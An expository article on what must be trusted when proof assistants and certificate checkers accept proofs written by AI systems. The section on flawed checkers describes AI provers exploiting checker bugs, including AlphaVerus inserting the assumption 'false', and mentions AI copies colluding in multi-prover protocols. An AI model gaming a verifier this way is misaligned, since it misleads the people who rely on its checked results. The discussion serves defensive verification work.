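# Trusted computing bases and the soundness of proof checkers when AI writes the proofs

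## What has to be trusted when a computer accepts a proof?

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines state theorems and build proofs, and which checks those proofs step by step. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them when a proof is too long or intricate for referees to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After five years of work, the referees had found no error but would say only that they were 99% certain of the proof. Hales then led a project, Flyspeck, that rebuilt the argument inside proof assistants. It ended in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work, and Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), estimates its length at about 500,000 lines of proof script.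 Engineers also use proof assistants to prove that software does what its designers specified, and AI systems now write formal proofs as well.

A reader who believes a theorem because a program accepted its proof is relying on that program, the compiler that translated it, the machine that ran it, and the people who wrote the theorem down. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be right. Designers of proof assistants try to keep it small by having one component, the kernel, decide whether to accept each proof. A mistake elsewhere in the proof-building software can then make a proof fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

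### A proof in six lines

A formal theory has a language, which fixes what counts as a statement; axioms, which are statements accepted without proof; and rules for deriving new statements from existing ones. HOL Light uses a theory called higher-order logic, which *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) presents with ten rules and three mathematical axioms. Four of the rules are enough for a small proof. The notation {p} ⊢ q means that q follows from the assumption p, and ⊢ q means that q follows without assumptions.

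- ASSUME gives {p} ⊢ p for any statement p.
- REFL gives ⊢ t = t for any expression t.
- MK_COMB takes f = g and a = b, where f and g are functions, and gives f(a) = g(b).
- EQ_MP takes p = q and p, where p and q are statements, and gives q.

None of HOL Light's ten rules turns s = t into t = s, so this step needs a proof. The proof uses the fact that HOL Light treats equality as a function that takes its two sides one after the other, so "s = t" is shorthand for (=) applied to s and then to t.

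| Line | Result | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {s = t} ⊢ s = t | ASSUME |
| 2 | ⊢ (=) = (=) | REFL |
| 3 | {s = t} ⊢ (=) s = (=) t | MK_COMB on lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | ⊢ s = s | REFL |
| 5 | {s = t} ⊢ (s = s) = (t = s) | MK_COMB on lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | {s = t} ⊢ t = s | EQ_MP on lines 5 and 4 |

To check line 3, a program looks up lines 2 and 1, confirms that both are equations and that the function can take the argument, then writes down the new equation and carries over the assumption. It can do this without any information about what equality means or why anyone chose these steps. A proof in this form, with enough detail for a checker to verify it without searching, is called a certificate.

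Omitting any one of these comparisons can make the checker unsound. Another of HOL Light's rules, ABS, derives (λx. s) = (λx. t) from s = t, where λx. s is the function that sends x to s. The rule requires that x not occur free in the assumptions. Suppose a programmer forgets to test for this. ASSUME gives {x = 0} ⊢ x = 0, and the faulty ABS then gives {x = 0} ⊢ (λx. x) = (λx. 0). Applying both functions to 1 gives {x = 0} ⊢ 1 = 0. Substituting 0 for x turns the assumption into 0 = 0, which REFL proves, so the assumption can be dropped. This leaves ⊢ 1 = 0, from which every statement can be proved.

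### Soundness, consistency and truth

Take a checker C and a theory T. C is sound for T if, for every statement s and every certificate c:

> if C accepts (s, c), then T proves s.

"T proves s" means that some derivation of s from T's axioms by T's rules exists. The definition covers every certificate, including one built to fool the checker, and requires no assumptions about the prover, which is the person, search program or AI model that produced the proof. It does not require the checker to accept every valid proof, so a program that rejects everything is sound but useless. The same kind of guarantee can hold between two checkers. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, a thesis about a prover built in eleven levels, shows that whenever a higher level accepts a proof of a statement, a proof of it exists at the lowest level.

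A theory T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, so its consistency does not depend on the checker. The forgotten condition in ABS makes the checker unsound for higher-order logic but does not affect the consistency of higher-order logic itself. Conversely, if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, so a sound checker for T may accept a proof of 1 = 0.

A theorem can be false of the real world even when the theory is consistent and the checker is sound. An engineer may add the axiom that a certain valve closes within ten milliseconds, and derive from it that a tank never overflows, when the real valve takes fifty. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, limits his claims accordingly: "I am talking about derivability, not about truth." He splits belief in a machine-checked theorem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the certificate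 really is a derivation, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what people claim it means. No machine can settle the second question, because the claimed meaning is informal.

These distinctions help explain a proof of False when one turns up. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), a Lean collaboration of more than fifty people, distinguishes a soundness bug, where the kernel certifies False without contradictory assumptions, from a case where the user has made such assumptions. Lean's history shows that a theory and the program implementing it can diverge. Carneiro recalls in *Lean4Lean* that he had proved the theory of Lean 3 consistent, assuming that standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel.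 The developers of Lean 4 added features to the kernel, largely for speed, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. Some additions also changed the theory, so the old consistency proof no longer covers it directly.

### Theorem values and stored proofs

Two classic designs confine trust to a small kernel, and the older problem behind both is limited memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF ("Logic of Computable Functions") stored its proofs in full, on a computer that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than a megabyte. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, discarded the proofs and kept only their results.

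The device is a data type for theorems. The only functions that can create a value of this type are the kernel's, one for each rule. Line 3 of the proof above becomes a call to the function MK_COMB with two theorems as its arguments. The function returns a new theorem if they fit and fails otherwise. Programmers can add any search procedures they like, called tactics, but even a tactic full of mistakes can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. HOL Light and Isabelle both follow this LCF design.

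With this design, a sceptic gets no document to examine afterwards and has to trust the kernel as it ran. The sceptic also has to trust the programming language, because its type system protects the theorems from other code. Adams gives two examples of how this protection can fail: code that alters the statement of a theorem after its proof, and a "trojan horse" that replaces one of the trusted components.

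The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, requires a stored proof. Paulson quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's formulation, under which a proof assistant satisfies the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Rocq, formerly Coq, stores proofs as terms. According to the Coq manual, tactics build an expression in a core language, and the kernel, a type checker, verifies that the expression has the type corresponding to the theorem. Peano Lab's course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that testers can also corrupt a stored proof on purpose to see whether the checker rejects it.

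The risk here is that the second program can also have bugs, and it depends on how much work the certificate leaves that program to do. *What is a formal proof?*, a 2016 essay on the blog Mathematics and Computation, points out that Rocq's stored terms are not full derivations. They omit much of the reasoning about which expressions are equal, and the checker has to recompute it, which makes the checker a bigger program than one that only matches patterns.

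Experts disagree about how different the two designs are. Harrison holds that an LCF prover satisfies the de Bruijn criterion in a sense, because the proof exists briefly and the kernel checks it during that time. Paulson calls LCF an alternative to the criterion, not an implementation of it. The Coq manual uses the phrase more loosely than either, for any small and clearly bounded trusted part of a larger program. Much of the disagreement is about terminology, since an LCF kernel can be made to write its steps to a file. Steven Obua's work lets Isabelle/HOL check such logs from HOL Light.

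The essayist at Mathematics and Computation thinks stored proofs add no confidence, because the benefit comes from a second, independent implementation of the kernel, which can just as well rerun the original scripts. Günter Rote replied in the comments that a checker for elementary steps can accept a proof from a buggy system without inheriting the bugs. He also noted that the exported steps of Flyspeck came to about 100 megabytes compressed and reportedly replayed much faster than the scripts. The essayist may well be right about proofs shared between colleagues, but Rote has the stronger case when the prover is unknown, because rerunning a script means running the prover's code. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run, and that building a determined attacker's library can compromise the machine running the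 check. The essayist concedes that adversarial settings call for different rules.

### The layers of the trusted computing base

Whichever design a proof assistant follows, its kernel sits in the middle of a stack that starts with the logic, and each layer can fail in a different way.

1. The logic. Its rules may permit a contradiction. Harrison reports that early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, let users define a constant by a formula that mentioned a type which the constant itself did not. Let c stand for "all members of this type are equal" and leave the type open. Then c is true for a type with one member and false for the type of truth values, so true equals false.
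2. The kernel code. The rules may be right and the program wrong. Two variables can share the name x and differ only in type: one a truth value, the other of some unspecified type α. The function that takes the first x and returns the second is constant. Replace α by the type of truth values without renaming anything, and the two variables merge, which turns the constant function into one that returns its input. Harrison writes that almost all implementation bugs in the HOL family have involved the renaming of variables.
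3. The compiler and runtime. Lean users can let compiled code carry out a long calculation and have the kernel take the answer on trust. If the compiled code and the kernel would ever compute different values, that difference is a way to prove something false.
4. The operating system and hardware. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and turn a rejection into an acceptance. Harrison considers the remedies for such "soft errors" well established, and Pollack's advice is to rerun the check on an unrelated platform, since two of them would hardly make the same mistake.
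5. The parser and printer. The kernel works on an internal form of the statement, while the user sees text. Schmalz, writing to the Isabelle mailing list, brought up a parser that reads "False" as "True". Printing a formula and reading it back in would not expose a consistent swap of the two words. Pollack complains that discussions of LCF systems often overlook this layer.
6. The definitions. A definition can be circular. Popescu, on the same mailing list, discussed a type whose members are True and a constant cc, where cc is False if the type has exactly one member and True otherwise. If cc is True the type has one member, which makes cc False; if cc is False the type has two members, which makes it True. Isabelle 2016 rejects the pair, but a version that missed the circle would prove a contradiction. A definition can also be harmless and wrong: "a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself"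 lets in 1 as a prime.
7. The statement. The proof may be perfect and the theorem empty. Any claim whatever about "every field with six elements" is provable, since no such field exists.

An independent checker, written separately from the kernel in another language and run on another machine, gives good protection against errors in kernel code, compilers and hardware. It does not protect against a flaw in a logic that both programs implement, or against a wrong statement that both read correctly.

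The Lean developers give similar advice on checking. When Lean's editor marks a proof as accepted, the kernel has accepted it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. The mark appears even if an earlier lemma rests on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so a careful user also prints the list of axioms and confirms that it contains only Lean's three standard ones. The developers recommend a tool named comparator for proofs that may be malicious, among which they include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The person who wants the theorem writes the statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it replays the export through Lean's kernel, an independent checker written in Rust, or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the original statement. According to The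 Lean Language Reference, the user must still trust the logic, the comparator tool, the sandbox, the statement, and the absence of a bug common to all the checkers.

Large projects often depend on code that joins the pieces of a proof and lies outside all seven layers. In HOL Light, the main Flyspeck theorem is that the Kepler conjecture holds if two other results hold. One result came from about 600 separate HOL Light sessions and the other from a program that the team generated in Isabelle/HOL. Adams describes how a routine outside the logic connects the first result to the rest. The Equational Theories Project settled 22,028,942 possible implications between algebraic laws. Bolan and colleagues proved 10,657 of them and disproved 586,925 in Lean, then derived the remainder with programs outside Lean. No kernel checked that last step, although it is elementary and an error in it is unlikely.

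### How small is a kernel?

The size of a proof checker matters because of an objection that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised in 1979. They argued that a published proof gains credibility gradually, as mathematicians read and use it, whereas people can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack answers that people should read the checker. If it is short and the logic is simple, understanding it is no harder than understanding an ordinary journal proof, and anyone who understands it has grounds to believe everything it accepts. But reading the checker is less work than reading the proofs only if the checker is shorter. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, one of the makers of the prover NQTHM, that for years a doubter would have done better to read all the proofs NQTHM had checked than to read NQTHM, because the program was longer.

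HOL Light comes closest to Pollack's ideal. Harrison puts its kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml code, and pqnelson, in *HOL Light*, counted 396 in a September 2016 version, excluding blank lines and comments. By contrast, HOL Light performed roughly 1.3 billion primitive steps for the main text of Flyspeck, according to Adams's figures.

Other kernels are much larger, and it is hard to tell exactly which code belongs to them. A question on the Coq forum, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, cites a figure of 18,000 lines. According to the reply, the developers had merged the kernel with the stand-alone checker, so the trusted code now also includes parts of two general-purpose libraries. Open Hub's *languages summary* counts 346,185 lines of code in all of Coq, including 242,588 of OCaml. By these figures, the kernel is about 7% of the OCaml, though they come from different snapshots. For Lean,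 Floris van Doorn tentatively estimated 20,000 lines in reply to Dvořák (2025), *Trusted codebase size*, and 6,000 to 8,000 for external checkers that can handle Lean's main mathematical library. He added that Lean's kernel was not designed to be as small as possible. When a user asked about the size of the proof assistant Agda's kernel in *Small Kernel* (2019), Jesper Cockx replied that it was very hard to measure, because most parts of Agda's core had no independent type checker and their code was mixed with the translation of user code.

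Line counts understate the trusted base, since 400 lines of OCaml still depend on the OCaml compiler and everything the compiler runs on. They do help show where Pollack's answer is practical. One person can read and understand the kernel of HOL Light, but hardly anyone will do that for 20,000 lines, so users of Lean and Rocq depend more on specialists' review and on agreement between separately written checkers.

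## Can a simple checker rely on a far more capable prover?

A sound checker can rely on a far more capable prover because soundness assumes nothing about the prover and covers every certificate, including those that only a very capable prover could devise. The checker processes a string of symbols in the same way whether a student, a faulty search program or a superhuman AI system wrote it. It therefore avoids the risk a reader faces when judging an argument by someone much cleverer, who may have hidden a trick where the reader will not find it.

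Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, proved a theorem of this form in Coq. Their checker is a function, refute, that takes a formula F and an "oracle" O, which is their name for whatever supplies the certificate:

> for all F and O, if refute(F, O) = true, then F has no solution.

They point out that a mistake in the oracle's code cannot make a positive answer wrong, because the theorem holds for every oracle. In *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, Chihani, Miller and Renaud recommend checking provers' individual outputs for a related reason. Provers are large and keep changing, so a proof that a whole prover is correct would be hard to complete and soon out of date.

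The argument needs two premises. First, the checker must be sound as a running program, not just as a design. Otherwise it can accept false statements. Second, some certificate must be short enough for the checker to process. If there is none, a true statement stays uncertified, however capable the prover. Even when both premises hold, the guarantee covers only what the checker accepts. A prover can still withhold a proof or choose which true statements to prove.

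### Solutions and the absence of solutions

SAT solvers are programs that look for solutions to logical formulas, and engineers use them to check hardware and software. A formula consists of clauses, each of which lists alternatives joined by "or". A solution gives every variable the value true or false so that each clause has at least one true alternative. Take three clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
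3. not x or y

A solver might answer "satisfiable: x and y are both true". Anyone can confirm this by looking at the clauses one at a time, without information about how the solver found the values. Now add a fourth clause:

4. not x or not y

The formula no longer has a solution, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which contains nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that security analyses often depend on such answers, for example "no attack path exists". A sceptic could try all four combinations of values for this formula, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

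The solver can support its answer with a certificate, which lists further clauses that follow from the formula and ends with the empty clause. The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can make it true. This example, from Philipp, needs only two lines in a format called LRAT. The file represents x as 1 and y as 2, and a 0 marks the end of each list.

| Line in the file | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
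| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 1 0 1 2 0 | 5: x | 1, 2 | Assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 0 5 3 4 0 | 6: empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

The hints list the clauses to use, in order, so the checker never searches. It accepts a new clause only if every solution of the earlier clauses also satisfies it. To see why, suppose that some solution of the earlier clauses made an accepted clause false. The checker's starting assumption, that every alternative in the new clause is false, would then agree with this solution. So would every value that the hinted clauses force, because each of them has only one alternative left. The last hinted clause would therefore be false in the solution, which contradicts the fact that the solution makes all the earlier clauses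 true. If clause 4 is missing, every line that passes this check is true when x and y are both true, so no sequence of such lines can end in the empty clause, whoever writes it.

LRAT also allows steps that add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one afterward. Solvers use these steps, for instance, to avoid examining symmetrical cases twice. The same reasoning still works, except that each step now guarantees only that some solution remains, not that the same solution still works.

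When Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote, recent SAT competitions required the DRAT format, which lists the new clauses without hints. Its designers wanted certificates to be easy for solvers to write, but this left the checker to search for the hints, and it may have to work through thousands of forced values to confirm a single line. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues therefore use a fast, unverified program to read the DRAT file, find the missing hints and write an LRAT file. A verified checker reads only the LRAT file. The unverified program may contain mistakes, and may even turn an incorrect DRAT proof into a correct LRAT one, which does no harm because only the LRAT proof has to be correct. Some solvers now write LRAT directly. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT certificate can take less time than solving the formula with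 CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

The annual SAT competitions audit solvers' answers with cake_lpr, a verified LRAT checker whose soundness proof extends down to its machine code. The CakeML project built cake_lpr, and its page *Verified Proof Checking* lists what a user still has to trust: the definitions of the input parser and of the problem, the proof assistant HOL4, and a formal model of the processor and its surroundings.

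The parser is on the list because a certificate proves something only about the formula that the checker read. Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions. When a problem was contradictory only because of a withdrawn assumption, Sundance still returned "unsatisfiable" and produced a proof. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof, but it refuted a different problem from the one posed.

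### Certificates that are too long

Certificates for hard problems can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues proved that every two-colouring of the positive whole numbers gives some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² the same colour. Their DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes (Szeider, 2026, *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*). Szeider's tool checks a certificate while the solver is still writing it, without storing it. He used it to turn 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem into a Lean theorem. Memory use depends on the number of clauses still needed, not on the length of the file, and checking a certificate of about 500 gigabytes required less than 4 gigabytes of memory.

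Because the certificate is not stored and cannot be re-examined later, Szeider proved his soundness theorem for every possible input stream. A garbled or malicious stream can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. He calls a component "trusted" if a fault in it could lead to a false theorem and "adversarial" if a fault could only stop the build. The solver is adversarial in this sense. For speed, the tool relies on Lean's option of trusting compiled code, which adds the compiler, the runtime and the code that reads the stream to the trusted computing base.

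A prover can also shorten certificates by leaving steps for the checker to recompute, as Rocq does, but this makes the checker larger or slower. Nobody has found a format that guarantees a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. Some claims of unsatisfiability can still be checked quickly if the checker may use random numbers and tolerate a tiny chance of error.

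### Checking with random numbers

Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two square matrices A and B. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test in 1977. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br), and compares it with Cr. This takes three million multiplications, because the checker multiplies a matrix by a column three times.

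Here is a small case with a wrong answer:

> A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), true product AB = (19 22; 43 50), claimed C = (19 22; 43 51)

If r is (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. If r is (0, 1), the true product gives (22, 50) and C gives (22, 51), so the checker rejects. Two of the four possible columns reveal the error.

If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns r expose the error. In that case D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j, and the test misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row. If all the entries of r except the j-th are held fixed, row i of Dr is a fixed number plus either 0 or d, depending on whether the j-th entry is 0 or 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2 in each round. After 20 rounds with fresh random columns, it is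 at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes a version that needs only one random number. The checker does its arithmetic modulo a prime p, picks a random r, and uses the column 1, r, r², and so on. For matrices with n rows, the probability of error is at most (n − 1)/p, so a large enough prime makes it tiny in a single round.

This guarantee also covers every prover, because the bound holds for every wrong matrix C and depends only on the checker's own random choices. However, the prover must commit to C before the checker makes those choices. A prover that knew r would be (1, 0) could change the second column of C undetected. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the checker accepts a wrong matrix. A prover that may submit a million wrong matrices, each facing 20 new rounds, has about a 61% chance of getting at least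 one accepted. With 60 rounds per matrix, the chance falls below one in a trillion.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test the prover sends one message. In an interactive proof the checker, usually called the verifier, asks a series of questions, and the prover answers each before seeing the next. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for such a protocol. Some prover must be able to convince the verifier of each true claim with high probability, and no prover, even one with unlimited computing power, may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false claim.

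They illustrate this with graphs, which are networks of points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that two graphs differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. This is another claim that something does not exist, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for it in general. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph was picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the labels, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

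Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE establishes exactly how much a verifier can check in this way. IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof whose verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. It includes unsatisfiability, because a program can try each combination of values in turn and reuse the same memory. *iSMC* (2026) applies the theorem to checking whether every possible behaviour of a system has a required property.

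The theorem limits the verifier's work but not the prover's. Thaler writes that straightforward implementations of general protocols would have taken the prover trillions of years, and that researchers have made some of them practical only in the past decade or so. A recorded conversation is also weaker evidence than an LRAT file, because a later reader of the conversation cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance.

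A more capable prover can still certify more true claims. Shu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 tasks, of which 40 required several rounds of interaction, 36 required a single certificate, and the rest used existing tools such as Lean. They designed the protocols so that a false claim would pass with probability at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million, whichever model acted as prover. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 62 tasks and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra solved 41. On the 40 multi-round tasks, Sol failed eight and Terra seven after finding the right method, for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Every claim was true, so the experiment measured how often the models could convince the verifier and did not test whether they could deceive it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same division in *Self-Proving Models*, by Amit and colleagues,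 where soundness must hold against every prover but the model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over typical inputs.

Some protocols question two provers separately and compare their answers. Their soundness depends on the provers being independent, and *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) acknowledges that the verifier cannot check this. Two copies of the same AI system might well give matching false answers without communicating.

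IP = PSPACE also applies only to computations with a complete mathematical description. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that consult a source that has no such description, such as a human expert or the web. No interactive proof can cover all of these computations efficiently, because the result may depend on every answer from the source, and the verifier would then have to check them all. The paper gives protocols for two special cases. In one, the result stays the same if a small share of the answers changes, so the verifier can check only a random sample. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 459 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing every false answer.

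### Argument systems

Many deployed systems use a weaker guarantee to get much shorter proofs. In an argument system, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one should take more computing power than any prover has. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is an argument that consists of one short message. Blockchains use SNARKs to confirm long computations without repeating them.

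The false proofs exist because of how the prover commits to its answers. In constructions that go back to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, the prover writes a very long proof in a redundant format, so any error shows up in many places. It sends only a hash of this proof, a fingerprint of perhaps 256 bits. The verifier then asks to see a few random places in the proof and checks them against the hash. There are far more possible proofs than hashes, so some proofs must share a hash. A prover that could find two such proofs could change its answers after seeing the questions. Finding them by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit hash, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

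The prover's capability therefore matters here. More hardware alone would hardly help it, but a better algorithm might. An AI system that discovered a fast way to find matching hashes could prove false statements to a verifier whose code has no bugs. Chen and colleagues use "computational soundness" for this weaker guarantee, which holds only against provers with limited computing power, and "statistical soundness" for the guarantee that holds against unlimited provers.

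Sending the proof as a single message gives a dishonest prover another way to cheat. Since the verifier can't send questions, the prover usually derives the verifier's "random" questions by hashing its own message. It can do this in private, changing the message and hashing again until it gets questions it can answer convincingly. A one-in-a-million chance of fooling the verifier on each attempt is then far too high, because a computer can make a million attempts in moments.

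Designers sometimes also rely on unproved mathematical assumptions about how often a false proof escapes detection. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* links to a November 2025 analysis of papers that disproved one such assumption, the proximity gaps conjecture. Some parameter choices turned out to be risky, while others remained provably safe.

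Proof assistants can remove some of these doubts. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used Lean to examine a system that the company StarkWare uses to prove that programs have run correctly. The system translates the claim "this program ran to completion" into equations, and a cryptographic protocol then certifies that the equations have a solution. Avigad and colleagues proved that if a solution exists, the program did run to completion, provided that a certain random number lies outside a small set of bad values. They assumed that some of the code that assembles the equations is correct, and their theorem does not cover the cryptographic protocol as a whole.

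### When the checker has a flaw

If a checker is unsound, the universal guarantee no longer holds, and the prover's ability and motives matter again. How much they matter depends on whether invalid certificates arise by accident or from a search for ones the checker will accept. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a flaw makes a checker accept one in a billion invalid certificates.

| Source of the invalid certificates | Number submitted | Share that hits the flaw | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
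| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest mistakes | 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001% |
| Blind search at 1,000 per second for 30 days | 2.6 billion | 1 in a billion | about 93% |
| Search guided by the checker's source code | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The same flaw has a negligible chance of causing a false acceptance in the first row and is almost certain to cause one in the last. Repeating the check does not help, because a deterministic checker that accepts a bad certificate once will accept it every time. Repetition helps with Freivalds' test because every round uses new random numbers.

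Real flaws often fit this pattern. Philipp tested several unverified checkers for solver certificates, in a project where AI agents wrote verified replacements. One of them, lrat-check, accepted the empty clause with no hints, so a single line was enough to "refute" a formula that has a solution. Another, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it mistook −010 for −8 and found a contradiction between two unrelated variables. A working solver is unlikely to write either of these certificates, so years of ordinary use might never expose the flaws. A prover that tried unusual certificates would soon find them.

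A prover can search in this way without intending to deceive. If training rewards an AI system whenever a checker accepts its output, exploiting a flaw in the checker earns the same reward as a valid proof. Exploiting a flaw is the only way to earn that reward for a false statement, and it may be the easier way for a difficult true one. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system for generating verified programs, whose model learned to insert the assumption "false", from which everything follows. AI systems have also found flaws in the kernels of proof assistants.

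A long record of accepting ordinary proofs is weak evidence that a checker will reject false proofs from a capable prover. Tests with false certificates are more informative. Philipp's two verified LRAT checkers rejected all of about 3,200 invalid inputs, including corrupted hints and supposed refutations of formulas that have solutions. Such tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of, whereas a soundness proof covers every certificate, as long as the checker that runs is the one that was proved sound. A second, independent checker also makes deception harder, because the prover must find one certificate that both programs wrongly accept.

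## How do proof assistants gain stronger methods without trusting more code?

A kernel small enough to read accepts only small steps, and a large theorem can need billions of them. Designers can support a stronger method by expanding it into kernel steps, which adds nothing to the trusted computing base, or by proving it correct and letting the kernel run it. They can also speed up the kernel's arithmetic, or run compiled code and trust its answer, which adds the most to the trusted computing base. Milawa, a theorem prover from 2009, instead replaces its own proof checker with a stronger one, but only after the old checker has accepted a proof that the replacement is safe.

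### Derived rules

A derived rule is a program that carries out a common pattern of reasoning by calling the kernel's rules. One of Milawa's rules gives ¬A ∨ A for any statement A, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Another, called Cut, takes A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C and gives B ∨ C. No primitive rule swaps the two sides of an "or", so Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, derive one:

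| Line | Result | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ∨ B | Given |
| 2 | ¬A ∨ A | Propositional schema |
| 3 | B ∨ A | Cut on lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C |

A short program, called a builder, produces these lines for any A and B, and other builders can call it. The kernel still checks every primitive step, as it does with tactics in HOL Light and Isabelle, so nobody has to trust the builders.

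The drawback is that the proofs get long. Moving the brackets in (A ∨ B) ∨ C to get A ∨ (B ∨ C) takes eight of Milawa's primitive steps, and every use of the derived rule repeats all eight. Because builders call other builders, the number of steps multiplies.

### Computational reflection

With computational reflection, the user defines a test as a function in the logic, proves once that the test is reliable, and then lets the kernel run it, so nobody has to write out the proof steps.

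Suppose a logic defines "n is even", written Even(n), by two rules: Even(0) holds, and Even(n + 2) follows from Even(n). An expanded proof that a million is even starts from Even(0) and applies the other rule 500,000 times, for a total of 500,001 steps. The reflective proof uses a function f that returns true or false:

> f(0) = true, f(1) = false, f(n + 2) = f(n)

The user proves by induction that, for every n, if f(n) = true then Even(n). For 0, the claim holds because Even(0) is true by definition. For 1, the claim holds because f(1) is false. If the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 2, because when f(n + 2) is true, so is f(n), which gives Even(n) and therefore Even(n + 2).

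The user shows that a million is even by applying this theorem to 1,000,000 and proving that f(1,000,000) = true. In Lean or Rocq, that proof is one use of reflexivity, because the kernel treats two expressions as equal if they compute to the same value. The certificate therefore contains only the theorem, the number and the reflexivity rule. Going from a million to a billion adds three digits to the certificate but makes the expanded proof a thousand times longer.

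The kernel still has to apply the equations for f 500,001 times, but the certificate no longer has to list those steps. This takes less work overall because the kernel doesn't store the intermediate statements or check them one by one. The user can also choose a better test. For example, a function g might divide n by 2 and return true if the remainder is 0. Once the user has proved g reliable, the kernel can do a single division instead of half a million steps.

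In proof by reflection, the user writes a procedure f in the proof assistant's logic, proves that every statement f accepts is true, and then has the kernel run f instead of checking a long proof. This adds no code to the trusted computing base, as long as the kernel already has an evaluator. If f could accept a false statement, the user could not prove the theorem about it. HOL Light's kernel has no evaluator, so every step in the calculation of f must become a separate theorem, and reflection saves much less work.

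Lean's tactic "decide" follows this pattern, and it works well when the calculation is finite and not too large. Sometimes a general proof makes the calculation unnecessary. In *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) study chips that hide a secret number by splitting it into two shares, using arithmetic modulo q. Their earlier work used automated solvers to confirm a security property for q = 5, covering all 33,554,432 possible true-or-false functions of the two shares. The encryption standard ML-KEM uses q = 3,329, for which the number of such functions has more than three million digits, so no test could try them all. Their new Lean proof covers every positive q in five lines, because the property follows almost directly from the definitions.

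### Arithmetic inside the kernel

Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so a million is a million nested successors, and even one division would take a very long time. Lean's kernel therefore stores numbers in binary and passes the main arithmetic operations to GMP, a widely used library for large numbers.

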